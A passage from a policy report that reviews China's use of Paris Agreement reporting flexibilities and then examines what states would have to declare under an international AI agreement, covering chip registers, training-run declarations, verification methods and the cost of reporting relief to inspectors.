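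The extra two months China could claim for commenting on the draft might explain part of the delay, but not all. Until the report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers objected to the undated plans, the missing explanation about quality control or the gaps China had skipped.

### What other governments asked

For now, the best public record of anyone pressing China on its gaps is its written exchange with other governments. Japan, South Korea, New Zealand, Australia, Canada, the UK and the EU sent questions on April 7 and 8, 2026. The UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026) compiles these questions and China's answers as of May 27. Chen presented China's report to governments on June 13.

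Japan asked which sectors or statistics were preventing China from reporting data two years old, and what China was doing about them. The EU asked much the same about the missing inventory for 2022. China answered both in almost the same words. It said that it has a vast territory and a huge number of emission sources, that different statistics follow different production cycles, and that it takes time to collect the data, check them and have the competent government bodies review them. China did not name any particular sector or statistic, but it mentioned a work plan, issued in 2025, that sets out who does what in preparing future reports.

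South Korea asked why there was no annual series from 1990. China answered more specifically this time, stating that it has no consistent, comparable annual data covering all five sectors over the whole period. It gave the example of land use, where the calculations need data from before 1990 because China tracks each change of land use over a 20-year interval. It will build an annual series from 2020 onward and "explore the possibility" of going back further.

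New Zealand and the EU asked about projections, which China had left out, saying it had no official model. China told New Zealand that it had not made enough progress to include projections in its second report either, and that it was looking for financial and technical support. It told the EU that the main obstacle was the lack of long time series, including in the emissions inventory. China is allowed to leave out most past years, and it argues that it cannot project future ones without them, so one concession has become the reason for another. It hopes to develop the capacity in the "mid-to-long term".

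The EU also asked about the transport, injection and underground storage of carbon dioxide, which China had neither reported on nor listed in its table of claims. The EU understood that commercial storage was already operating in China. China replied that its projects were still moving from the pilot stage to commercial use and that reliable statistics were not yet available.

One of Canada's questions was about evidence that doesn't come from the reporting government. In an atmospheric inversion, scientists measure the concentration of a gas in the air and use a model of how winds carry it to estimate the emissions that produced it. China answered that its inventory team had compared its own figures with published inversions but did not use inversions as a regular check. It argued that they were still too uncertain and varied more from year to year than its own calculated figures.

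Inversions are uncertain, but their larger swings don't show whether they or the inventory are closer to the truth. The swings could be noise in the model, or real changes that an inventory misses when it applies the same factor every year. China does use satellite data for one source, counting fires to estimate emissions from straw burned in fields.

Some of China's answers seem to have had little checking. When Canada asked about AI use in the inventory, China said it had used none, although it wrote in its own report that "machine learning analysis" had helped update the figures for the carbon content of waste.

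### How other large developing countries did

Brazil is the most useful comparison because it is also a large developing country with complicated farm and forest emissions. It submitted its report on December 13, 2024, and chose a centralized review. The UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2026) sets out where Brazil claimed relief.

| | China | Brazil |
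|---|---|---|
| Years in the inventory | 2005, 2020, 2021 | Every year from 1990 to 2022 |
| Gases | Six | Six |
| Written quality control plan | No | Yes |
| Numerical uncertainty of the trend | No | Yes |
| Relief on projections | Yes | Yes |
| Review | Centralized, in Bonn | Centralized, in Bonn |

Brazil's example makes it harder to argue that a large developing country can't produce a quality control plan, a trend estimate or data only two years old. It doesn't prove that China could have done the same, since Brazil may have kept better records in the 1990s.

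Brazil's openness also exposed it to more criticism. The table of findings on its inventory lists about 70 points where reviewers made recommendations, many of them about forests and waste. A country that reports 33 years in detail gives reviewers far more to criticize than one that reports three. A government worried about its image may therefore value the relief more for limiting criticism than for saving work.

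The Government of India submitted its *2024 Biennial Transparency Report (BTR)* (2026) on April 30, 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

China was also among the minority of countries that the experts did not visit. A list the UNFCCC (2026) published on May 19 covers 82 reviews. The experts traveled to the country for 65 of them, including those of Mexico, South Africa, Malaysia and Thailand. Thirteen reviews took place in Bonn, including those of China, Brazil, Indonesia, Argentina and Pakistan, and four African countries had theirs together in Kigali.

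China was not unusual in claiming relief or in giving no dates. In the first synthesis (UNFCCC, 2025), 47 of the 66 developing countries claimed relief, and they gave no time frame for nearly half of it. But most of those that claimed relief on the first year of their series or on uncertainty aimed to do better by their second report. China made no such commitment on either point. By contrast, one unnamed country told the UNFCCC in 2026 that it meant to use the results of its review to rely less on flexibility over time.

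### Real limits or convenience?

China may be reporting as much as it can, given its vast economy and patchy old records, or it may be able to report more and be claiming relief because nobody can refuse it. The evidence points to the first explanation for some claims and to the second for others.

The evidence that China faced real limits is strongest for past years. China has had to fit older land data to a classification it adopted for a national survey in 2019, and few countries could easily rebuild farm and forest statistics from 1990. Some data have also become worse. Since 2015 China has not released provincial figures that separate coal from underground and surface mines, which leak different amounts of methane. The inventory team therefore had to apply an average emission factor from 2014 to coal mined in 2020 and 2021. Official statistics no longer include firewood, and a steel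 yearbook stopped printing figures for each type of product after 2016.

These are real handicaps for the people compiling the inventory. But the missing coal figures are harder to call a handicap for the Chinese state as a whole, because one of its own authorities presumably decided to stop releasing them. The Paris rules do not distinguish between a government that cannot collect data and one that has stopped collecting or publishing them.

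China's claim about the latest year is weaker. In answers compiled in May 2026, China told other governments that non-fossil sources had supplied 21.7 percent of its energy in 2025 and that wind and solar capacity had reached 1,840 gigawatts by the end of the year. So it had some energy statistics for 2025 within five months, and energy accounts for more than three-quarters of its emissions. Its carbon market covers over 60 percent of its carbon dioxide emissions, according to Chen, and the companies in it report measured data that the inventory team already uses. A full inventory needs more detail than headline energy figures, and farm and forest data probably take longer. But China says that part of the delay is review by government bodies, and the government largely controls how long that takes.

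China also states that it has none of the models and scenarios it needs to publish official projections. Yet it reported that it would need about 25 trillion yuan of climate finance between 2024 and 2030 and another 243 trillion by 2060. It took these estimates from a review of studies by Chinese universities, research centers and an investment bank. China did not use outside research in the same way to forecast its emissions. Politics is one likely reason, since other governments could compare an official emissions forecast with China's targets, whereas a large estimate of financial needs supports its case for aid.

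China has enough people and money for this work. According to Gao and colleagues, 32 ministries and departments took part in the report, more than 300 experts drafted or checked it, and they held over 100 meetings. The government spent about 3 trillion yuan on climate-related programs between 2020 and 2022. It also received grants from the Global Environment Facility to prepare the report, as developing countries are entitled to.

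Critics could also point out that China teaches other countries how to report. UN Climate Change (2026), the UNFCCC secretariat, announced a training partnership with China's environment ministry, based on a letter of intent signed at the COP30 climate conference in 2025. The first workshop, held in Wuhu, China, in July 2026, brought together 27 experts from 24 developing countries and included training on how to apply the flexibility provisions. A senior ministry official said China has trained more than 10,000 experts from developing countries, though that figure seems to cover climate work in general.

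The training is weaker evidence against China than it looks, because someone can know the reporting rules perfectly and still have no livestock count for 1993. It does count against China's claims that depend more on skill than on old data, such as those about the quality control plan and the trend estimate.

Nitrogen trifluoride is an intermediate case. China may well have had no statistics on it in 2024. But it told Canada that it surveys the makers of fluorinated gases every year, and nitrogen trifluoride is a fluorinated gas. If the survey leaves it out, adding it should cost China little, since it already runs the survey. If the survey includes it, China's stated reason was wrong.

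Partial evidence available to outsiders suggests that China needed relief for the distant past because it lacked data, and for everything else usually because it had not made the reporting a priority. China might have good explanations, but nobody has required it to give them. Its second report is due by December 31, 2026. China had filed no part of it by May 20, according to the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, and no other country had filed a complete one by June 11, according to Jean (2026), in *TER implementation and outlook*. Even with full relief, China will have to add 2022 and 2023 to its inventory, which would double its annual series to four years. Reviewers are unlikely to visit China, whatever it chooses, because the UNFCCC plans to conduct most reviews of the second reports from Bonn or from the experts' own desks.

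## What states would have to declare about chips and training runs

China's reviewers worked from rules that governments had agreed on for each gas and year, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent list for AI. The fullest attempt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose researchers believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone if built under present conditions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the training of more capable models. They concede that there is no political will for this, but a milder agreement would need many of the same declarations, and the draft lists them with numbers.

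### What the declarations would contain

The draft's basic document is a register of chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips within the country or abroad, a state would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Broken chips would stay on the register until that body certified their destruction, so that a state could not report chips as scrapped and then repair them.

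The register leaves out how much electricity each site can draw, which is strange because power is one of the few figures an outsider can check independently. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. If a site that declared that many chips drew 20 megawatts, its operator would have to explain the difference.

Under the draft, a state must report any training run above 10²² operations before it starts, and nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a three-hundredth of the 100,000-chip run worked out earlier. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. Once the run starts, the developer must report any changes to the procedure and hand over saved copies of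 the model on request, including the finished one.

Under this draft, the technical body would run safety tests itself rather than have states declare the results, and would use what it found to decide whether the limits should change. It would not have to trust a government's account of its own models, but developers would need to give foreign testers access to their most valuable software.

Scher and colleagues also outline earlier stages that require much less. In one, the United States and China exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. The reports cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, as well as the location and capacity of data centers.

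How much a state would have to declare depends on the thresholds, which vary widely between proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, three of which name a size at which a training run needs a license or monitoring. Those sizes range from 10²² to 10²⁵ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips can do 10²² operations in about a week. At that speed, the same chips would take about 20 years to do 10²⁵.

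| Declaration | Who holds the data | How often it changes | How inspectors would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Data center operators; sellers have sales records | Whenever a site adds or retires chips | Match serial numbers on site and compare totals with sales |
| Chip transfers | Seller, carrier, customs office, buyer | With every shipment | Compare the shipping papers and watch chips leave and arrive |
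| Sites and power | Operators, utilities, planning offices | Over months, as builders add capacity | Satellite images, visits, power meters |
| Training run, before | Developer | Once per run, plus amendments | Read the code and data; recalculate the operations |
| Training run, during | Developer and data center operator | Continuously | Resident inspectors, cameras, sensors, saved copies of the model |
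| Training run, after | Developer and data center operator | Fixed once the run ends | Rerun samples of the logged work |
| Safety tests | Developer or testing institute | With each new model or test | Repeat the tests on a model shown to be the same one |

### What companies already have to report

Most of the data in the table belong to companies, so a state can declare only what it can obtain from them through its own laws or investigators. Existing laws cover models better than chips.

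The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to a declaration of training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers must also keep technical documents for the authorities, including records of the computing resources, time and known or estimated energy used in training. Those with systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. The act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which would worry a rival government most.

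California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to disclose chip counts or data center locations.

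President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the US Commerce Department to require companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. The order initially set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The closest existing equivalent to a chip register is in US export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that data centers with special advance approval to receive controlled chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Other buyers do not have to keep such logs. For them, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, has license applications and export filings, which show how much sellers have shipped over the years but not what is on site today.

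Governments could also collect reports from the cloud companies that rent out chips, much as they use banks to watch for money laundering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out two gaps in this approach. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report on it, and one that rents chips can stay below the reporting threshold by splitting a training run among several providers, as launderers split deposits.

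A European government could therefore use existing law to learn a good deal about the largest commercial models, but it would need new legislation or a special survey to declare its chips.

### Checks that need the state's cooperation

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the developer train the declared model as described? Does the model meet the agreed rules? Have known data centers done any work that their operators did not declare? Are there data centers that nobody declared? Access to declared sites helps answer all but the last question.

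Chip counts are the simplest check. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the operator first submits the export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the delivery records. Inspectors then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the list. If a share *m* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With 5 percent missing, 100 checks find one more than 99 percent of the time. With 1 percent missing, 100 checks find one 63 percent of the time, and it takes about 300 checks to reach 95 percent.

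However, inspectors cannot find unlisted chips by sampling from the list. They also have to pick chips from the racks and check whether each one is on the list.

Inspectors also have to watch for fakes. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald summarize the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want the company being inspected to send its representatives' names and credentials beforehand, so that inspectors can check them on arrival. Inspectors should also make sure the machines run.

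A chip can also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge came from at most 1,000 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and possible within about a year. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more cautious, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. The two assessments are compatible because Avellar and Grunewald were judging a tool for export control, where making smuggling more expensive is already useful, while Scher and Thiergart assumed that a well-resourced government was trying to cheat.

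To check training runs, inspectors need records of what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator logs the chips' work, and inspectors rerun part of it in a data center that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results. They then add up the explained chip-hours and ask whether the rest would be enough for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 40,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their rated speed for 90 days, and the records explain 95 percent of that work. The unexplained part is:

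40,000 chips × 0.05 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is six times the ceiling in MIRI's draft, so even records that are 95 percent complete would not rule out a violation. The same records would be good enough for this site under an agreement that covered only training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more. Both conclusions assume the chip count is right. If the site really held 60,000 chips, the 20,000 unlisted ones could do 6 × 10²⁵ operations without leaving a gap in the records.

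Developers will not want foreign inspectors reading their code and data, so much of the research is about checking records without seeing them. One tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from a file. It does not reveal the file, but it lets the owner prove later that nobody has altered it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a data center produces commitments as it works. The owner later brings the original data to a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. The commitments show that the data are genuine, and software that both sides have agreed on tests the data against the rules and releases only the verdict.

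The commitments could come from security features inside the chips or from separate devices on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network approach, in which the devices record the data entering and leaving a cluster as raw evidence of what the cluster did. The method covers only declared clusters.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss a cruder option that needs no access to code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could cap the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together.

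Some agreements might restrict research as well as the size of training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code of declared runs for forbidden new methods. This works because a developer that experimented on a small secret cluster might still need a large, monitored one for the final training.

Before running safety tests, inspectors must make sure they have the right model, since a developer could submit a weaker one. One safeguard is confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected code together and ran it on data each side kept hidden from the other. Harack thinks the approach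 could work at scale now for commercial models, but would not trust it to protect state secrets from a determined American or Chinese attack. The demonstration involved willing partners, so it is weak evidence that the approach would work between rivals. An authentic result can also come from a poor test, and MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research notes that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

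The MIRI draft already allows sensitive facilities, such as those of intelligence agencies, to have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to less of the site. That is a kind of reporting relief, but the reason for it is secrecy rather than a lack of capacity.

### Checks that work without it

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* classes methods that need little or no access to the suspected state separately. These methods matter most for finding undeclared data centers.

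Analysts can spot large data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, but it usually has an array of cooling towers or large chillers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to detect data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

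Electricity data have similar limits. Satellites can see transmission lines and substations, but consumption records come from utilities, so a foreign government would need the utilities' cooperation or would have to obtain the records by spying. A steady 10-megawatt load could come from a data center, but also from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital.

Supply-chain records are more promising because so few companies make the parts. The research group Epoch AI, working from public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Because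 American companies design most AI chips, sales records would help Washington more than Beijing unless the agreement made both sides share them. Those records do not cover chips that China designs and makes for itself.

Spies and whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't detect. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence among the methods closest to ready, but say their effectiveness is unclear. It depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblower programs and interviews also work better if the state cooperates, at least by not punishing people who talk.

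When one of these methods points to a suspicious building, inspectors have to go inside. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" per country a year, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

The table shows how far each method depends on an accurate declaration.

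| Method | State's consent | Value if the declaration is wrong or missing | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Needed | Low: inspectors have no reliable list to match | Now |
| Timing chips' replies | Needed | None for unlisted chips | About a year for export control; longer against a state |
| Compute accounting | Needed | Low: the total chip-hours are unknown | Years |
| Network devices and sensors | Needed | Limited to the clusters that have them | Months to years |
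| Confidential model tests | Needed | None for undeclared models | Now for commercial models |
| Satellite images | Not needed | High for large sites | Now |
| Sales and supply records | Needed from supplier countries | High: they help to estimate the total stock | Now, with gaps |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Not strictly needed | High but unpredictable | Now |

Even the methods in the last three rows are more useful with a declaration. A satellite can find a large data center without a declaration, but the discovery is evidence of cheating only if the state had promised to list all its data centers and left that one out.

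### How soon it could work

The main studies differ on timing largely because they assume different amounts of access. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also found that most methods needed years of research, though inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips at once. Yet Scher and colleagues believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately. It would station inspectors in data centers permanently and require operators to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors could not verify.

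So a government could have an agreement soon if it accepts foreign inspectors in its data centers. Otherwise it has to wait for the technology, and how long is uncertain. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in perhaps several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues also prefer external devices for existing chips, but expect that cheats could get around both the devices and the on-chip features until researchers solve a long list of problems, including how to tell from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

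A more basic disagreement is over whether hidden data centers can be found. Under the MIRI draft's timetable, authorities would find and register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and everything above 16 within two years. Each government would search its own territory, using sales records and police powers that foreigners lack, which is reasonable if the government is honest. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders could reliably detect only clusters of around 10,000 H100s or more, over 600 times the draft's final threshold of 16. If a state actively hid its chips, they could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their estimate rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

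The problem gets harder with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three, few enough to hide in an ordinary commercial building. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training. Without such a ban, an agreement would have to lower its thresholds regularly, and states would have to declare smaller and smaller clusters.

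## What each kind of relief would cost inspectors

Governments wrote the Paris reliefs for national emissions, which usually change by a few percent a year, so a three-year-old inventory still gives a fair idea of current emissions. AI changes much faster, and a developer can finish a large training run in less time than a developing country has to comment on a draft review. How much damage each relief would do in an AI agreement therefore depends heavily on how long a run takes.

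### How long a training run takes

Suppose an agreement makes states declare every training run of 10²⁶ operations or more. An H100 working at 40 percent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run needs:

10²⁶ operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is 29 days on 100,000 chips. Newer chips are much faster. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives measured training speeds for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, on three generations of Nvidia chips.

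| Chip | Useful operations per second | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure used here | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| H100, measured | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 31 days | 315 days | 8.6 years |
| GB200, measured | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ | 11 days | 110 days | 3.0 years |
| GB300, measured | 1.23 × 10¹⁵ | 9 days | 94 days | 2.6 years |

The H100 test used 1,024 chips. Larger clusters usually lose some speed, so the times for 100,000 chips are probably a little short.

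Some of these runs would take too long to be worth doing. Epoch AI estimates that a developer gains nothing by training for longer than about 8.6 months (with a range of 6.1 to 14.2), because it would do better to start later with better chips and methods. So nobody has a good reason to spend eight years training on 1,000 chips. A run on 10,000 H100s would be borderline, at nine and a half months, but 10,000 GB300s could finish it in three.

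SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, is at the other extreme. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power. If the whole site worked on one run at the round speed above, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Repeating the largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take about ten days.

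Frontier runs still take months because developers keep making them bigger. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run a year after Grok 4's July 2025 release would have used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take all of Colossus 2 seven weeks. But a treaty threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations would cover runs that take less and less time.

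### What evidence is left afterwards

Statisticians can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions years later from the fuel records kept by mines, railways, ports, power stations and trading partners. They add the fuel the country produced and imported, then subtract what it exported or stored, to estimate how much it burned. This works because nearly all the carbon in burned fuel ends up in the air. China, for example, recalculated its 2005 inventory almost two decades later.

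Air measurements provide a second check, at least for some gases. The best-known case is CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. Governments had agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010, but emissions rose again after 2012. By 2019 scientists had used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China. No government had declared that production. The method works less well for carbon dioxide, because plants and soils also absorb and release huge amounts of it, but fuel records are strongest for that gas.

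A training run leaves much less behind. The chips look the same afterwards and go on to other work. Electricity bills are the closest thing to a fuel record. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says one chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so 2.9 million chip-days use roughly 70 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. (If all of it came from coal, the run would emit about 70,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the ordinary Paris rule, a country emitting more than a billion tonnes a year may ignore half a million tonnes as insignificant.) *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests estimating a site's total operations from its energy use, but warns that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. A data center that spent the month answering users' questions could have a similar bill.

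Public models are a partial exception, since outsiders can often estimate how much computing went into them. But Epoch AI bases its counts on notable models that developers have announced, so unannounced models are missing. It also says the true number of published models well below the frontier could be four times its projections.

The model itself does survive, and it is easy to copy. A model made of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. If inspectors learn of a forbidden run a year late, they can ask for the model to be deleted but can't be sure they have found every copy. Carbon dioxide is also hard to remove once emitted, but warming depends on the total that all countries emit over decades. One country's hidden emissions for a year therefore add little, and the country can make up for the excess with deeper cuts later.

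Late evidence about training is useful if someone made a reliable record at the time. If a state produced cryptographic commitments while its chips were running, inspectors could check the original data months later, so the state could hand over the details late without much loss.

### Later data

Under the Paris relief, the data in a report submitted in December 2026 may end with 2023. The delay can be longer for some events, because reports come every two years. The data in a December 2024 report could end with 2021, so an event in January 2022 might not appear until the December 2026 report, almost five years later.

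A three-year lag in a chip register would hide most of the computing power of a country that is expanding in AI. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a country's stock grows at that rate, it becomes 2.5³, or about 16, times larger in three years, so the register would list only about 6 percent of the country's present computing power. Even if inspectors visited every listed site and counted every chip correctly, they would know almost nothing about the other 94 percent.

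The record for a single site has risen even faster. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Colossus 2 had no working capacity in February 2025. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, so if declarations can use three-year-old data, a new site could open and run for most of a year before a declaration had to include it.

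The chips would also be near the end of their use in training frontier models. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. If a register reported a new chip three years after its release, inspectors would have less than a year of that period left.

A lag in declaring training runs would be worse still. Inspectors would learn of the 29-day run almost three years after it ended, and of the 290-day run more than two years after. Of the H100 examples, only the pointless run on 1,000 chips would still be going when they learned of it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls for warnings that arrive before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorized advantage. A declaration this late would mainly be a historical record, because if the largest runs grew fivefold each year, they would be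 125 times bigger by then.

Outsiders can recover some of the information inspectors would lose about sites and chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. The estimate relies on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures, and what is known about the supply and efficiency of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. These figures are current and useful, but they don't show what anyone trained on the machines.

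### Fewer items

The Paris Agreement lets a developing country leave up to four of the seven greenhouse gases out of its reports. The counterpart in an AI agreement would be letting a country leave out a type of chip, a class of data center, or one of the declarations, such as those on training runs or safety tests.

Leaving one type of chip out of a register could omit a lot of computing power. Google does much of its computing on TPUs, chips it designs itself and gets from the chipmaker Broadcom. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. A register limited to Nvidia's products would leave out all of them. That quarter's TPUs, working together at the round speed, could do 10²⁶ operations in a day and a half.

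A government might instead offer to declare only the data centers that its leading AI developers use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors would not know what the rest was being used for, or whether a developer had begun renting some of it.

How much outside evidence can help inspectors depends on what the state leaves out. Sales and customs records cover many kinds of chips, but inspectors may have nothing except a whistleblower or an intelligence report to reveal an omitted training run. The same is true of omitted safety tests, which take place inside a company and leave no physical trace that a foreign government could look for.

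### Less detail

The Paris Agreement lets developing countries describe uncertainty in words and use cruder methods for smaller emissions sources. An AI declaration under similar rules might give a national total, such as "about one million AI chips", without the chips' locations or types.

If a country reports only a total, without locations, inspectors won't know which sites to visit. They could still compare the total with sales, but a satellite image of an unfamiliar data center wouldn't show that the country had left it out, because the total might already include it.

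Without chip types, inspectors don't know how much computing the chips can do. By the measured speeds above, a GB300 does the work of more than three H100s, so 100,000 chips might finish the run in nine days if they were GB300s, or 31 if they were H100s. An analyst who knew a site's power use but not its chip types could easily be wrong by a factor of two. At the usual 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, the Huawei site's 170 megawatts would imply 170,000 H100s, about twice Epoch AI's estimate.

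A vague statement of uncertainty is also more serious here than in an emissions report. A 1 percent error in a count of a million chips is 10,000 chips, which is enough for the whole 290-day run. Outside estimates are much rougher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is about 130 times as wide as the 10,000-chip error. Such estimates can show that a declaration is badly wrong, but inspectors need the state's own serial numbers to find a small discrepancy.

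### Higher thresholds

A relaxed threshold lets a country skip items that are too small to matter. This works well for emissions because harm is proportional to the quantity emitted. If China leaves out 0.007 percent of its emissions, its report omits 0.007 percent of its contribution to warming.

A 1 percent exemption would let a country with a million chips leave 10,000 of them undeclared. Its declaration would be 99 percent complete, but the undeclared chips could still carry out a training run that the agreement is meant to catch. The run would take 290 days on H100s, which is somewhat longer than Epoch AI's best estimate of the longest sensible run but within the estimate's range. On GB300s it would take 94 days.

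The amount allowed under a percentage limit also grows with the country's stock. If the country's computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, then after three years 1 percent would be about 156,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the run in 19 days. Under a fixed ceiling of 1,000 H100-equivalents, the run would still take eight years. The Paris rules have both kinds of limit and apply whichever is lower. For a country with a million chips, the fixed limit would provide nearly all the protection.

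The ceiling must be set in computing power, not number of chips, because chips get faster. Performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, so a limit of "1,000 chips" would allow about four times as much computing after three years. Better algorithms weaken even a limit on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that they reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year (its range is two to six). At that rate, three years from now 1,000 H100s could take about 107 days to match what a training run of 10²⁶ operations achieves today.

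Exempting every site below a certain size is riskier than exempting small sites only up to a combined limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so they prefer to track chips rather than data centers. The Paris rules address the equivalent problem by capping the combined emissions of all skipped sources as well as the emissions of each one.

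A reporting threshold exempts smaller sites, where outside evidence is weakest. Satellites reliably detect clusters only down to about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less attention, so investigators have fewer documents and witnesses.

### No site visits

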